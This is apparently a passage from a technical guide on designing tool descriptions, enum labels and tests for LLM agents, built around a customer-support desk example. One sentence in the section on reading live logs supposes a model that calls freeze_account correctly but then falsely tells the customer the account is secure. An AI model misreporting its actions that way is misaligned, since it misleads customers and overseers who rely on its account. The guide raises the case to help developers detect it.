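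Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini write fuller descriptions for the tools in a benchmark of 231 tasks. To find limits and examples, the researchers ran the tools on requests that should succeed and requests that should fail. Across four models, the new descriptions raised agents' task completion rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points. They also raised the median number of steps by 67 percent, and performance fell in 4 of 24 combinations of model and subject area. For three of the models, the original scores came from an earlier study, so other differences between the two sets of runs may have affected the comparison.

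Stating limits was not always the most useful addition. These are GPT-4.1's success rates on the finance tasks:

| Description | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% |
| Purpose and limits | 47.5% |
| Purpose and when to use the tool | 67.5% |
| All five components | 57.5% |

Hasan and colleagues suggest that badly written limits were partly to blame. One generated limit on a share-price tool mentioned a "contradiction" that "requires disambiguation", which gives a model no information about what the tool can do. A useful exclusion names a specific case, such as "does not stop logins". The best combination also varied by model and subject, so these percentages don't show that guidance on use always matters more. They also measure task completion rather than whether models stretched the labels.

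OpenAI likewise advises developers to state when a model should not use a function. These exclusions must also be accurate. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools to models and found that 3,449 gave wrong meanings for parameters. A model will make the wrong call even if it follows such a description closely.

#### Contrasts between neighbours

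A description that is clear on its own may not distinguish a tool from a similar one. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names. For the priority list, the developers could define "high" as "service down for some customers" and "critical" as "service down for all customers". These definitions differ by one word, and neither mentions how the customer feels.

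Names can also express a contrast. Rosenberg describes experiments in which people learned matched opposites, such as "raise" and "lower", more easily than pairs like "reach" and "down". If the desk has block_outgoing_payments, the tool that reverses it should be called unblock_outgoing_payments, not restore_account, which could suggest that it also recovers deleted data. No one appears to have tested whether matched names or references to neighbouring tools reduce how much language models stretch labels.

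Technical writers in the aircraft industry follow a stricter rule. In Simplified Technical English, a controlled form of the language for maintenance manuals, an approved word generally has one meaning. "Fall", for example, means to move down by the force of gravity, so a writer has to say that pressure decreases, not that it falls. In their standards for tool descriptions, Wang and colleagues similarly tell developers to use terms consistently and avoid words with multiple meanings.

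At the support desk, for example, if "critical" means a total outage in one tool, no other tool should use it for an overdue invoice. This rule prevents developers from adding conflicting meanings, but it can't remove the ordinary meanings a model has already learned. Its effect on stretching is untested.

#### A way out and a reminder

A model that must fill in a field needs a truthful option for every case. The furious customer's ticket about a wrong invoice doesn't fit the definition of "high" or "critical", so the list needs a value for tickets that aren't about an outage. When developers can foresee the case, a specific value such as billing_problem is better than none_of_these because it gives the model a label for that case. The best evidence for this technique is that an escape value worked in *PhantomFill*, but that experiment concerned missing facts, so the support is only indirect.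 Developers should also check whether the model overuses the escape value.

When no tool fits a request, the model can make no call. OpenAI offers a setting that removes this option by requiring the model to call at least one function. A desk that uses this setting needs a tool such as pass_to_colleague for requests that no other tool fits. Liu and colleagues' tests with unsuitable tools showed that instructing the model to point out when no tool fits is a weaker remedy.

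Repeating a definition near the point of use has more direct support, because models in the translation study followed a definition more often when one copy came after the sentence. The support desk's application can add a one-line reminder after each customer message. It can also put the definition into the value itself, such as all_customers_down, so that the model has to write the condition when it chooses that value. No experiment appears to test this for enums. In Le's results, longer wording in field names sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, which is a reason to test the approach before relying on it.

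#### Rules in code

A model can't change a setting that it never writes. Microsoft's engineers would have preferred to leave the search setting out of the tool, and they advise developers to set such values on the server in a finished product. In OpenAI's example, an application already has the number of the order a customer wants refunded, so the refund tool should have no field for that number and the code should supply it.

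The desk can treat "critical" in the same way by asking the model for a fact instead of a priority:

```json
{
  "name": "report_outage",
  "description": "Records how many customers have lost service. Does not record anger, urgency or money owed.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customers_without_service": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["none", "some", "all", "not_stated"]
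      }
    },
    "required": ["customers_without_service"]
  }
}
```

The code marks the ticket critical only if the value is "all". It also supplies the ticket number, and the word "critical" no longer appears in anything the developers give the model. The model can still get the fact wrong, for instance when a customer with a login problem writes that "nobody can get in". The code can check the claim against the firm's monitoring system, if it has one. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* advises more generally that applications should validate what a model supplies.

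Code can also control which tools a model sees. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) argues that even a relevant tool can do harm if the model sees it too early. For example, only the search tool is useful before an agent has found a message. If the agent can also see a tool that acts on the message, it may call that tool prematurely. By the same reasoning, the desk could hide archive_ticket until a colleague has confirmed that nobody needs the attachments.

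### Testing the labels

None of these techniques guarantees that a particular model will follow a particular label, so developers have to test their own. They need three kinds of test case for each label:

1. Clear cases, which the specification covers and people would describe with the same word, such as an alarmed report of a total outage.
2. Near misses, which the ordinary meaning covers and the specification excludes, such as the furious customer with the wrong invoice.
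3. Cases of possible under-use, which the specification covers and the ordinary meaning does not, such as a cheerful message about a total outage.

Every case should state the relevant facts, or a model's wrong guess about them will look like stretching. Near misses for a tool should supply a value for each of its parameters, because models reject unsuitable tools much more easily when the details don't fit. The tools should return prepared results instead of running, so that a wrong call can't delete anything. When Anthropic improved its own tools, it set aside some test tasks to make sure that the improvements extended beyond the tasks it had worked on. The desk can do the same by using half of the cases to rewrite its labels and the other half to test them.

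The developers then run the same cases with different labels and an unchanged definition. Suppose there are 100 near misses and 100 clear cases, with these invented results:

| Label for the top priority | Near misses given top priority | Clear cases given top priority |
|---|---|---|
| critical | 22 | 97 |
| K7 | 6 | 95 |
| all_customers_down | 5 | 98 |

Replacing the word "critical" with the code K7 reduces the errors from 22 to 6, so the word accounts for about 16 of them. The model still recognises nearly all real outages with K7, which makes the comparison fair. The new name all_customers_down does about as well as K7 at avoiding errors and recognising real outages, and it is easier for colleagues to read, so the desk should adopt it.

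To test how strongly a model depends on the label names, developers can swap the definitions of "high" and "critical", remove any mention of the old names from them, and rerun the clear cases. A total outage should now get "high". If the model still chooses "critical", it is following the label's familiar meaning or a habit from training. As in the reassignment audit, this task is harder than following a narrowed definition, so the result can warn of a problem but can't estimate the error rate in live use.

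A test without errors leaves some uncertainty, which depends on its size. If each case has the same probability $p$ of an error and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on $p$ with 95 percent confidence:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent. For Microsoft's 1,135 calls, the limit is about 0.3 percent if the calls were independent. For archive_ticket, even a 1 percent error rate could cause many customers to lose their contracts, so the desk should also require a person's confirmation.

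Developers can find errors they didn't think to test for by reading logs from live use. Anthropic found that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, and fixed this by improving the tool's description. The company also warns that what agents leave out of their explanations can matter more than what they include, so developers should read the calls themselves. At the support desk, they should also read the replies to customers, because the model can call freeze_account correctly and still falsely say that the account is secure. They should sample tickets with no tool call too, to find cases where the model should have made one. Sorting the errors by label and type of request then lets them distinguish drift from scattered mistakes.

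Developers should repeat the tests whenever they change a label, a description or the set of tools. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a description can greatly change how often a model uses a tool. Developers should also repeat all the tests when they switch to a new model, even for labels that have never caused trouble. Anthropic reports that whether tool names work better with a shared prefix or a shared suffix depends on the model. Ronacher's tests also showed that a newer model can misuse a tool that older models handled correctly.
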